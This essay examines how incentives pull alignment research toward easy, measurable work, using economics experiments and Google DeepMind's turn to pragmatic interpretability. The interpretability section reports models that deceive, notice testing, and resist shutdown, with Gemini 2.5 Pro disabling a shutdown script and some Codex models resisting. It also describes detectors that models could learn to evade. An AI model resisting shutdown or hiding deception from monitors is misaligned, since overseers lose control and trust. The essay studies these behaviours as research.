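Researchers care about publication and their friends' good opinion as well as money. In alignment, these rewards can all favor the same work, because the field is small and a few funders pay for much of it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, Transformer's own main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The article quotes a light-hearted explanation for the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability from a 2024 paper by the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients.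 There is free pizza." It also quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who calls the surge "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

Interpretability is also the part of the field for which Wentworth made an exception. If Hendrycks is right about why people work on it and Wentworth is right about its promise, rewards have drawn people towards some of the more promising research. Rewards draw people towards whatever funders favour, and funders tend to favour easy work because they can see its results.

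Several of Wentworth's critics think that incentives explain most of the harmful streetlighting, and that recruiting people with stronger technical backgrounds, as he proposes, would therefore do little. A physicist who needs to renew a grant faces the same rewards as anyone else. Studies of other sciences have tried to measure how strongly researchers respond to such rewards.

### What a laboratory would like to be true

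Another of Wentworth's examples is the chief executive of an imaginary AI company. He wants to win the race to build artificial general intelligence, but he also needs a safety strategy, so he consults two well-known thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's views, read loosely, could be taken to permit it. The chief executive adopts the second thinker's views, and the version that spreads through his company is more favorable to racing than the original. He may want political cover, or he may be sincerely worried but bad at noticing his own wishful thinking.

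In this case the company selects the belief that the work it can do while racing will be enough. That belief then affects which projects its employees consider worthwhile.

There is a little evidence that company interests influence which projects researchers take on. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. This "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", they said, because few people want to spend months on something they may not be allowed to publish. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher as saying that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous and concern one company. Jacob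 Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspects that this would be harder today.

Planning for intermediate payoffs gives a company more occasions to act on these interests. The imaginary team's lie detector would suit the company well, since it could put the detector into a product and also present it as progress on safety. A careful demonstration that the detector stops working on more capable models might be more useful to the world, but the team would have to get it past the reviewers. The payoffs that a laboratory programme delivers are therefore likely to be more favourable than its researchers' findings as a whole.

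Substitutes gain most from this, because a company has commercial reasons to ask for more of them. The risk with stages is instead that a company that wants to believe the problem is nearly solved will treat a complete account of a small network as most of the way to a complete account of a large one. By-products seem fairly harmless here, except that a company may press for the tools that also help it build more capable systems.

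A belief that serves a company's interests can still be true. Shah works for Google DeepMind, but that doesn't weaken his argument about logistic success curves, and people with nothing to gain from racing also think that ordinary engineering will reduce the risk. Researchers outside the companies have biases too. Transformer cites a paper that raises the concern that people worried about powerful AI may read too much into signs of "rogue" behaviour. Alarming demonstrations are also intermediate payoffs, and a non-profit whose donors fear catastrophe could drift towards producing them as easily as a company could drift towards building detectors.

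The danger is greatest when a programme falls short and someone has to decide whether its partial results are enough. In a company, the people deciding may have a product waiting to launch. If the researchers wrote down at the start what the fallbacks would leave unsolved, they can compare the launch plan with that list. Otherwise, they will be arguing about how much is enough just when the company most wants a low standard.

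## What do studies of research and innovation show about this pull?

Economists studying laboratory games and medical research have measured something like the pull towards easy work. In the most direct of these studies, the pull appears even among people who reason perfectly, have accurate information and don't answer to a funder.

### Five projects, one of them known

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) starts from a mathematical model in which a group of people choose among several projects over two periods. Each project has a low, medium or high payoff. Everyone knows how common each payoff is, but not which project has which. People choose in turn and can see what the others have picked. After the first period, everyone learns the payoff of each project that somebody tried, and they choose again. Several people can pick the same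 project, and each gets its full payoff.

Suppose five people can choose among five projects, each of which pays 0, 5 or 10 with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. An untried project is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 on average. Because the projects all look alike and people learn more from a wider search, the five each try a different one in the first period. In the second period they all move to the best one they have found. The chance that at least one of the five pays 10 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and there is a 25% chance that the best pays 5. The second period is therefore worth 7.97 per person on average, and the two periods together are worth 10.97.

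Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project yields 5. Anyone who picks it twice gets 10. Someone who tries an unknown project first gets 3 on average. In the second period, they have a 20% chance of getting 10, and otherwise they return to the known project and get 5, which averages 6. Their expected total is only 9, so all five people pick the known project twice. Each gets 10 instead of 10.97, and the group's chance of finding a best project falls from 67% to 0%.

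Each person is choosing rationally, because an explorer gives up 2 in the first period for an expected gain of only 1 in the second. But one person's exploring would also gain the other four 1 each. If four people agreed to try the four unknown projects while the fifth took the known one, the group would average 11.35 each, more than it gets with no information. The information does harm only because each person leaves the exploring to somebody else, which economists call free-riding.

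With these chances, the effect occurs only if the known project yields more than 4. Otherwise, people explore anyway. If it yields more than about 5.6, the group still never finds a 10, but its members earn more than they would have with no information. The effect also depends on having only two periods. With four, a lone explorer who tried one unknown project and then settled on the better option would average 21, against 20 for staying with the known project. People who expect to use a discovery for a long time therefore have more reason to look for one.

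Competition also helps. If only three of the five people can profit from the known project, the other two have to look elsewhere, and the chance of finding a best project rises from 0% to 36%.

### Rubies and diamonds

Hoelzemann and colleagues then tested the game on 180 people, mostly students, whom they recruited in December 2024 through an experimental economics laboratory in Vienna. Groups of five searched five mountains online. Each mountain hid a topaz (a 60% chance), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). In one version the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11. Each person played 20 games of two periods, and in some games the experimenters revealed one mountain's gem to everyone at the start.

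In the main version, which 120 people played, groups that started with no information found a diamond in every game that had one. Groups that could see a ruby found one in only 46% of those games. After adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimated that seeing a ruby lowered the success rate by 56 percentage points. Group earnings fell by about 5%. Showing a topaz made no detectable difference.

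The overall fall in earnings is small partly because a ruby is worth more than half as much as a diamond. Groups that could see a ruby earned more than groups with no information in the first period, but earned less in the second, by more than they had gained. Someone who judged them halfway through would have thought the ruby was helping.

These players did better than the model predicts for perfectly selfish and rational people, who would never have found a diamond once they had seen a ruby. Players who were more risk-averse on a separate test were more likely to take the ruby. Practice didn't seem to help, as players were no more likely to pass up the ruby in later games.

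Competition weakened the effect, as predicted. When only three people could profit from a mountain in each period, showing a ruby lowered the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, though the evidence for this smaller drop is weak. When only one person could profit, the effect disappeared.

### Genes that looked promising

People may behave differently in a career than in an hour of hunting for gems, so Hoelzemann and colleagues also looked at how scientists search more than 19,000 candidate genes for the causes of human diseases. They give the example of Tangier disease, a rare condition that leaves patients with very little HDL cholesterol in their blood. In 1982 a study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and researchers concentrated on it. The cause was a different gene, ABCA1, which scientists identified only in 1999. For Gardner syndrome, a disorder of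 the colon, the early leads were weak, so researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991. The two diseases had been the subject of similar numbers of publications.

Two cases chosen to fit a theory are weak evidence for it, so Hoelzemann and colleagues tested theirs with DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They counted the top 10% of scores as breakthroughs, the next 30% as medium and the rest as low. Then they took the highest-scoring gene that scientists had found for each disease before 2000 and checked whether scientists went on to find a breakthrough by 2019.

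In their headline result, which covers 3,864 diseases, a medium early find made a later breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely than a low one did, and delayed it by 2.8 years. Their main results table shows smaller effects (10.5 points and 1.7 years) for a sample of 4,760 diseases. The headline figures seem to come from a check that left out diseases with 25 or fewer publications.

Diseases with early medium-value finds may also differ from other diseases in ways that make breakthroughs harder. To account for this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used scientists' preference for studying genes that people share with laboratory mice, which exists because mouse experiments are cheaper. Scientists get to these genes about 2.6 years earlier than to comparable ones, but whether a gene is shared with mice has nothing to do with whether it matters for a particular disease. For Tangier disease, 7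 of the 27 candidate genes shared with mice were of medium value, compared with only 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome. Researchers on Tangier disease were therefore more likely to find a medium-value gene early, more because of which genes people share with mice than because of the disease itself.

This method, which economists call an instrumental variable, gives far larger effects, with breakthroughs 60 points less likely and taking 15.9 years longer. But these figures are not comparable with the others, because the comparison group here includes diseases that had their breakthrough before 2000, which are bound to look faster and more successful. The method may also be flawed, because a disease with more medium-value genes among those it shares with mice may have fewer high-value ones and so less to find.

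Two further checks also suggest that some of the missing breakthroughs may never have been there to find. DisGeNET's scores reflect all the evidence up to about 2020, so "medium" is partly a judgement made with hindsight. When Hoelzemann and colleagues used the database's 2015 scores instead, the effect on breakthroughs shrank to about 5 points and was only marginally significant. Among diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, the extra delay was about nine months, which could be chance.

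The evidence that scientists narrowed their search is stronger. After scientists found the first medium-value gene for a disease, the number of new genes explored per paper fell by 24% relative to the average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. The number also fell for diseases closely related to one with a known breakthrough, where a good target was more likely to exist.

A medium early find lowered the chance of a breakthrough by about 17 percentage points among diseases with the fewest scientists and by 4 points among those with the most. This difference fits the idea that competition helps, but the margin of error for the second group is so wide that the true effect there could be as large as in the first.

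The study is a working paper that has not been through peer review. Hoelzemann and colleagues revised it in June 2025, and it won a best-paper award at a conference that year. Tranchero (2026), one of its four authors, lists it on a CV as still under revision.

### Would a lie detector do the same?

No published study seems to have measured dilution in alignment research, so any estimate has to come from cases like these. In the laboratory, showing a ruby cut the chance of success by a little over half. In genetics, judging by the totals, around 40% of diseases with only weak early leads later had a breakthrough, so a 10.5-point gap is a relative drop of roughly a quarter.

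The same proportions can be applied to the earlier example of a programme with a 5% chance of a full solution. Losing 56% of that chance would be a dilution of 2.8 percentage points, and losing a quarter would be about 1.3 points. With the more valuable partial result, staging is worthwhile only if the dilution is below 1.9 points, so the larger loss would be too much but the smaller would not. With the less valuable partial result, the limit is only 0.1 points, and both losses would be far too much. These figures are very rough, but they show that a pull as strong as the ones in these studies would be big enough to matter.

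This comparison is fair only to payoffs that reveal little about the alternatives. In the model, the known project is a substitute, meaning that people learn nothing about the other projects by working on it. The medium-value genes seem to have been similar. Continuing to study them could have been sensible if scientists had learned a lot about related diseases from them. But a gene of medium value for one disease was only about 2.5 percentage points more likely than an otherwise unconnected gene to be a breakthrough for a closely related disease, compared with 23 points for a gene of high value.

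The model would change if the known project were a stage, so that work on it also taught people about the unknown projects. Suppose that anyone who works on the known project in the first period also learns the payoff of one unknown project, and that the five people together learn all four payoffs. Each person then gets 5 in the first period and an average of 7.95 in the second, for a total of 12.95, and the group finds a best project 59% of the time. In this version, people get the known payoff while they search. The study therefore gives no reason to think that stages do harm, but it is a reason to check that a supposed stage teaches people something about the hard part.

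Free-riding probably matters in alignment as well. Nearly everyone would benefit from a full solution, whoever found it. Those who found it would get more of the credit, but perhaps not much more. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up projects in science receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that came first. A researcher can therefore do quite well by improving a detector that someone else has shown to work, and hope that another group takes on the hard part.

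The director of a single programme can prevent this by telling four people to explore and paying them all from the same budget, which is how the group in the example gets its 11.35. Nobody can do this in a field of independent groups. Gao defended the field by arguing that a few stubborn people keep working on unfashionable problems. This model has no such people, because each person does better by waiting.

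Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest that organisations should delay releasing intermediate results unless they have strong evidence of a high-value lead. Doing so would have serious drawbacks in alignment. Superalignment's published experiment was still available to other researchers after the team was gone, but they got almost nothing from MIRI's secret programme. A group could instead publish its disappointing results more freely, since showing people a topaz, the equivalent of a disappointing result in Hoelzemann and colleagues' experiment, did no detectable harm. It could also say plainly what a promising method leaves unsolved, which might discourage researchers from crowding around it, though nobody has tested whether such a warning works.

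The paper's other suggestion is to map the whole area at once, as the Human Genome Project did for genes. In alignment, the nearest equivalent might be tools or surveys of problems that make many approaches easier to try. Such work fits fairly well with staged value, because other people can use it without being steered toward a particular approach.

### Paying people after they have had time to fail

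Changing when people get paid can also remove the temptation. If people in the five-project example are paid only for the second period, someone who stays with the known project gets 5, while someone who tries an unknown project first gets 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 on average. Exploring is then the better choice for each person because a failure in the first period no longer reduces their pay.

Gustavo Manso, who co-wrote the streetlight study, based a 2011 theory of innovation on this idea. He showed that the best way to motivate innovation is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. Paying for results from the start makes people stick to what already works. Paying a fixed wage lets them explore without losing pay, but gives them no financial reason to make the effort.

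In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory with a computer game about running a lemonade stand. Players began with a letter from the previous manager describing a strategy that had worked well in the business district. They could make small improvements to that strategy or move the stand and start again. The best location was the school, but it required a very different recipe and price, so players who moved usually earned less at first.

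The game lasted 20 periods. Some players got a fixed wage, some got half of all their profits, and some got half of their profits from the last ten periods only. Ederer and Manso called this last arrangement an exploration contract. A fourth group had the same contract, but the game ended early for players whose profits in the first ten periods fell below a set level. A fifth group also faced this rule, but players it stopped received a payment, which Ederer and Manso called a golden parachute.

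| Contract | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | Players at the best location at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration contract | 82% | 80% |
| Exploration contract with threat of termination | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat with a golden parachute | 59% | 65% |

The exploration contract also produced the highest average profits, even though it paid nothing for the first half. Fixed-wage players found the best location more often than those who shared all their profits, though that difference could be due to chance. But only 55% of fixed-wage players kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82% under the exploration contract. If researchers behave the same way, a funder who never asks for results may get a wide but rather aimless search.

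The threat of termination wiped out the benefit of the exploration contract. Ederer and Manso had set the required profit at a level that players could reach without leaving the business district, so the safest way to avoid termination was to keep refining the old strategy. A funder who cancels any programme without a useful result by its second year creates a similar threat, and producing a substitute is usually the easiest way to avoid cancellation. The threat would do less damage if the funder accepted only a stage as a useful result.

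The golden parachute is closer to what defenders of staged value want, because it softens the loss from failure without requiring anyone to succeed early. A funder could offer the same protection directly, for example by guaranteeing researchers a year's salary after an honest failure. The team would then be less dependent on producing a lie detector to keep its jobs, but the world would still have nothing to use if the programme failed. The evidence for the parachute is also weaker than it appears in the table, because the final column leaves out players whom the rule had stopped. When all players are included, those with a parachute were not clearly more likely to be at the best location at the end of the tenth period than those without one.

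Another team is repeating the experiment and has registered a plan to test at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in the United States (Huang, 2025, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*). In March 2026 the registry still listed the trial as ongoing and gave no results.

The best-known evidence from working scientists comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished biologists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI, a private charity, tolerates early failure and gives its scientists a great deal of freedom. Azoulay and colleagues describe NIH grants as having short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little forgiveness at renewal.

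*Incentives and Creativity: Evidence from the Academic Life Sciences* tracked the work, up to 2006, of 73 scientists who joined the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) between 1993 and 1995. It estimated that HHMI support raised a scientist's output by 39% and nearly doubled the number of papers among the most-cited 1%. The HHMI scientists also moved into new lines of research more often, and published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. In the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), a blog post about the study, its co-author Pierre Azoulay concludes that funders should reward "future performance, not performance today".

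HHMI chooses people it expects to do exceptional work, and it may see promise that their publications don't show. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, but they couldn't assign scientists to funders at random. Ederer and Manso later made a similar criticism of this whole line of research, including Manso's own study. They wrote that when data come from ordinary life, differences in incentives may not be entirely independent of the people who receive them. HHMI's funding is also generous and flexible, so some of the benefit may come from the money instead of the patience.

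Long-term success is also harder to reward in alignment than in biology or a lemonade game. Players on the exploration contract knew that their profits would count from period eleven, and the computer calculated those profits exactly. HHMI can ask experts whether a biologist's discoveries have held up. An alignment funder can tolerate failure for five years, but at the end there may be no agreed way to tell whether a programme is close to a full solution.

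### A robot that ignored the exit

These studies are all about people who explore too little. Some researchers worry instead that aiming straight at a very distant goal can be a mistake. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gave an early demonstration of this with simulated robots in a maze.

Lehman and Stanley used an evolutionary algorithm to find a control program that would get a robot through a maze. The algorithm makes many slightly different versions of the program, keeps some of them and varies those again. They compared two rules for choosing which to keep. The obvious rule keeps the robots that finish closest to the exit. Novelty search ignores the exit and keeps the robots that finish far from the places earlier robots reached. In the harder of their two mazes, 3 of 40 attempts with the obvious rule produced a robot that solved the maze, compared with 39 of 40 with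 novelty search.

The maze had dead ends close to the exit, and a robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it. The obvious rule, which rewarded robots for getting close to the exit, therefore kept rewarding robots that got stuck in those dead ends. Novelty search rewarded robots for reaching new places, and since it soon ran out of new dead ends, robots began to take the longer route.

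This result gives some support to people who distrust a direct assault on the hard part, since a team that measures its progress badly could spend years at a dead end. But the robots failed because they were scored by straight-line distance. Scoring them by the length of the remaining route would have led them out. The maze was also a toy problem in a small, closed space. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search usually failed too. The space of possible alignment research has no known boundary either.

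Lehman and Stanley could also recognise the exit when a robot reached it, even though the robots weren't looking for it. An alignment team that followed its curiosity would need someone who still knew what a full solution required and could notice when an unplanned result brought one closer. Novelty search also gives little support to the case for intermediate payoffs, because it never kept a robot for being useful. Under the same rule, the imaginary team would have little reason to build another lie detector after its first.

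## What happened when interpretability researchers turned to near-term payoffs?

The robots in Lehman and Stanley's maze got stuck because the score they had to improve was a poor guide to the exit. In 2024 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind had a similar problem with its own scores. In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up on completely understanding neural networks and would work on problems with nearer-term benefits. Within a week, a researcher at OpenAI published a defence of the old aim.

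### Neurons that mean several things

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by what happens inside it. A language model turns a sentence into long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. Anyone with access to the model can record these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern programme to work that Chris Olah and others published from 2017 onwards, first on networks that process images. Olah's group proposed that networks contain features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something a person would recognise. They also proposed that features connect to form circuits, which are small algorithms that produce a behaviour. If that is right, researchers could in principle list every feature and trace every circuit to get a readable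 description of the whole network. This complete reverse-engineering was the original aim.

Single neurons turned out to be a poor place to start, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network has to store more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons in overlapping patterns. Suppose the concept "dog" adds 1 to the first and second of three neurons, and "French" adds 1 to the second and third. A text about a French dog then produces the activations (1, 2, 1). Because the second neuron responds to both concepts, its activation alone isn't enough to tell whether a text is about dogs or about France.

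### A number to improve

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the overlapping patterns. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of just a few of them. In the example, it should learn the patterns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and report that both are present. Nobody tells it which concepts to look for. Designs differ in the details, but the training essentially makes this quantity as small as possible:

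reconstruction error + λ × number of patterns used

The first term measures how far the sum is from the original activations. The second penalises long descriptions, and λ sets how heavily.

Neither term in the autoencoder's score measures meaning. If French dogs come up often enough, the autoencoder can add a single entry, (1, 2, 1), for "French dog". Its score then improves because it reproduces the activations exactly with one pattern instead of two. But the network has no such concept, so the dictionary now describes the network less accurately.

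The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on this technique, hoping for a readable version of any activation, which would have made much of the rest of interpretability far easier. It found that autoencoders still worked on much larger models, and designed some that reconstructed activations more accurately for a given number of patterns. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, recalled its reasoning as "this is a number and we can try to do better on this" in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after publishing the new strategy. He doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024. Nobody expected an error of zero, which would have been a wonderful result, or could say what a smaller error meant.

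So the team tried to do something useful with the technique. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported using a model's activations to detect harmful requests, including those that users had disguised with jailbreaks (wording that gets round a model's safety training). They compared autoencoders with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. The imaginary team's lie detector is much the same as a linear probe. They expected the autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

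The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on 3,850 test prompts that came from different sources and used different jailbreaks than the training examples. A detector that used a single entry from the autoencoder's dictionary couldn't learn the training examples. One that used about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the test prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

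Smith and colleagues also ran a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions, and it did worse than on the original activations. The autoencoder had lost information that the detector needed, which is a fault in any tool meant to describe what a network contains. Doing poorly in the comparison would not by itself make the autoencoder a bad tool for understanding, because, as they point out, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent to find.

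The team didn't think this result alone justified a change of direction, but other results were similar. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders even at jobs that had looked promising for them, such as spotting faults in a dataset. Nanda co-authored that paper, so it isn't an independent check. The DeepMind team gave autoencoder research a lower priority and said the field had probably invested too much in it, but did not call the technique useless. In Nanda's summary, autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but cruder methods work better otherwise.

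A later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the scores themselves on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

The team drifted towards work that was easy to measure, even though nobody was pressing it for useful results. Its stated goal never changed, but for about six months its daily work was to improve two scores whose connection with that goal was unknown. The scores were easy to compute and kept getting better. The drift didn't come from a demand for payoffs, which is the cause that people who fear staged value expect, and trying to do something useful ended it. In the break-even calculation, the dilution from those useful tasks was probably negative, since the team would otherwise have spent longer on a method that wasn't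 bringing it closer to its goal.

However, a check doesn't have to be useful in practice to expose weaknesses. The test on artificial data has no practical application, and it showed the weakness of the reconstruction score more directly than the harmful requests did. Researchers who wanted no fallbacks could have run such a test in 2024. But artificial data may not resemble what goes on in a real network, so tasks on real models are preferable where they exist.

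### Two weeks, then find a task

The team had other reasons besides disappointment with its own progress and other people's. Most interpretability methods work poorly when models reason at length, use software tools and act over many steps, as people now use them to do. Models had also become more interesting to study. Some deceive people, exploit flaws in their instructions or notice that they are being tested, so researchers can now examine behaviour they could once only speculate about. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and cares most about the possibility that very powerful AI arrives in two to five.

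Under the new method, a project starts from what Google DeepMind calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would clearly help if reached. One example is stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Since those models don't exist yet, the team picks a proxy task, such as suppressing the same behaviour in a current model. Before adopting the task, researchers should ask whether success would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. They try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the instructions or reading the model's written reasoning, and move on to elaborate ones only if those fail.

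The Google DeepMind team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. They did this by subtracting a pattern found by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, despite all the effort that had gone into them, did no better. Google DeepMind concludes that researchers can do important work without deep understanding. It also acknowledges that the subtracted pattern might also have represented ideas about misbehaviour, in which case the intervention caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this, but a fuller account of the model would have settled the question.

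Another case shows both the strength and the limits of starting with simple methods. Researchers had found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through mathematics problems, would sometimes disable a script that was about to shut it down. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they never had to look inside the network. But this explanation didn't fully account for the behaviour of other models. Another organisation, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the same instruction in place. Nanda's team could only guess why, because it had no access to those models' internals.

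The new method lets researchers follow an interesting question for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, but they then have to find a task that shows they have learned something. If they can't, they should try another approach or another problem, and the team advises against extending the period more than once. The team answers the objection that this sacrifices breakthroughs for quick wins with "We think this might be true!" and says its members disagree about how much undirected work there should be. It still thinks the field has too much undirected work, because many researchers enjoy it.

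One success that Google DeepMind describes would have been hard to achieve under this rule. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic supervised a project that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two before they found a pattern in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character. Useful tests, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to jailbreak, came only after that. The rule would have given them four weeks, counting one two-week extension. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have failed if it had needed a task from the start. It thinks Lindsey's group can work well under looser rules because it has good judgement and can study new models before almost anyone else, but that most researchers can't.

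Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when its reasoning contains an open admission such as "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss any deception planned with more care. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the new approach, regards this as its pervasive risk, because the harder a team works on a proxy task, the more likely the task is to diverge from the goal.

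A less obvious danger is that some important problems have no good proxy task. The team thinks it is usually best to wait until models improve enough to provide one. Future models may, for example, reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The team considers detecting deception in such models "extremely important", but is too unsure what they will look like to study this productively now. Waiting may well be right, because planning the work before knowing what these models look like could be a mistake. But alignment has a deadline, and if a good proxy turns up late, the team will have little time to work on a problem it knew was important. The streetlight objection is strongest here, because the team is choosing problems partly by how easily it can study them.

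The team announced its change of course and gave its reasons, so the change was not a case of drift. A long-standing critic of the field thanked Nanda for this in the comments, noting that "Most people pivot quietly." The announcement also fits what the break-even calculation implies, that a team with very little hope of reaching its main goal should change the goal and say so. Asked whether it is giving up, the team answers "Maybe?" It has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but says its real goal was always for powerful AI to turn out well. On that view, complete understanding was just one possible stage on the way to that goal, and dropping it weakens the search for a full solution only if a full solution needs it.

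### Circuits small enough to check

Leo Gao thinks that planning for partial success may weaken the search for a full solution. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he notes that a programmer can look for a bug by making the program print messages and guessing at the cause, or by using a debugger, which shows exactly what the program is doing. People who switch to the debugger often find that they had been making wrong assumptions without noticing. Gao expects deep understanding of networks to help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as when one of them is that the model is scheming.

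His other argument is that the first very powerful AI systems will probably differ a great deal from present models. Someone who has made a model behave by trial and error has no idea when the fix will stop working, but someone who knows why it works has a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. Soares similarly complained that most alignment plans come with no reason to expect them to keep working after a jump in capabilities.

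Gao also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can replace part of a network's activity with what their explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs as well. They can also check whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. They know what passing such tests would mean, whereas they could improve the reconstruction score for months without knowing what they had gained. But every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao and his colleagues can devise, which means those tests can't show which of two methods is closer to passing. So for now they use weaker tests and plan to tighten them as methods improve.

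He acknowledges that this creates an incentive problem. A circuit that passes a stricter test looks no more impressive than an older one that passed a weaker test, so few people want to write the paper. He proposes that the field value rigour more, but researchers in other sciences respond strongly to rewards, so asking for a change in values may not be enough.

The best evidence for his optimism comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on computer code while forcing most of the connections to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The circuits that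 remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers which kind, and a later component copies that information to the place where the quotation has to close. When the researchers froze the rest of the network at its average activity, the circuit still did the task. When they removed only the circuit, performance collapsed.

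The researchers also tested a prediction based on another circuit. To decide how many closing brackets a list needs, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. If that explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The specially trained model they were studying did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Google DeepMind counts examples that researchers construct to test their own understanding as perfectly good proxy tasks, so this ambitious project passed a pragmatic test.

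Gao and colleagues describe serious limitations. Their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody will be able to build or fully explain a leading model this way. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, picking ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and other components that the explanation leaves out have 1,217 more. The researchers doubt that they could have traced the circuit without knowing in advance what task it performed. That is a problem for anyone who hopes that complete understanding will reveal behaviour nobody thought to look for. The researchers also accept that more capable models may do complicated things in ways that have no simple description.

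They have two ideas for avoiding the extra computation. One is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, in the hope that the same kinds of circuit recur in larger systems. The other is to link a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changing a readable part of the first produces the matching change in the second. In early trials, this linking worked well on one task and less well on another. They suggest trying it on a narrow subject such as deception, where it could support an argument that a particular model is safe. That would be the best kind of intermediate payoff, because the work would also advance the larger aim.

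### How much would count as full?

The commenter who argued under Gao's post that no person could hold everything a large AI system has absorbed also considered weaker goals. One was for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the system, given enough time. But to be sure of an answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it, which would again require knowing the whole network. Another was to settle for good arguments that fall short of proof. Even this is difficult, because when researchers disable one component of a network, others often compensate, which makes the disabled component look less important than it is. After weakening the goal this far, the commenter saw no reason to call it ambitious rather than pragmatic.

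The commenter still wanted most of the ambitious projects to go ahead, because they seem more likely to apply to very different future systems. The commenter objected to presenting a probably impossible goal and saying how good it would be to reach it.

Another reader gave what may be the best reason for seeking a deeper understanding of models without demanding a complete one. Suppose developers have a detector for deception and keep adjusting the model until the detector stops flagging it. This may remove the deception, or it may teach the model to deceive in ways the detector misses. Every method that works by suppressing a warning sign has this limit. Developers who understood what had triggered the detector could correct the cause instead, without understanding everything else in the network.

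How deeply interpretability researchers would have to understand a network depends on which part of it could hold dangerous plans. In a footnote, the DeepMind team describes networks as having some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect how well they perform. Interpretability has had successes with the clear structure, and the team is willing to ignore the tail or limit its effects. That policy is sensible if dangerous plans would show up in the clear structure. If a very capable system could keep them in the tail, partial understanding would fail in just the cases where people most needed it. This is a more technical form of the disagreement about whether partial results are worth anything, and nobody yet has the evidence to settle it.

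### From science to persuasion

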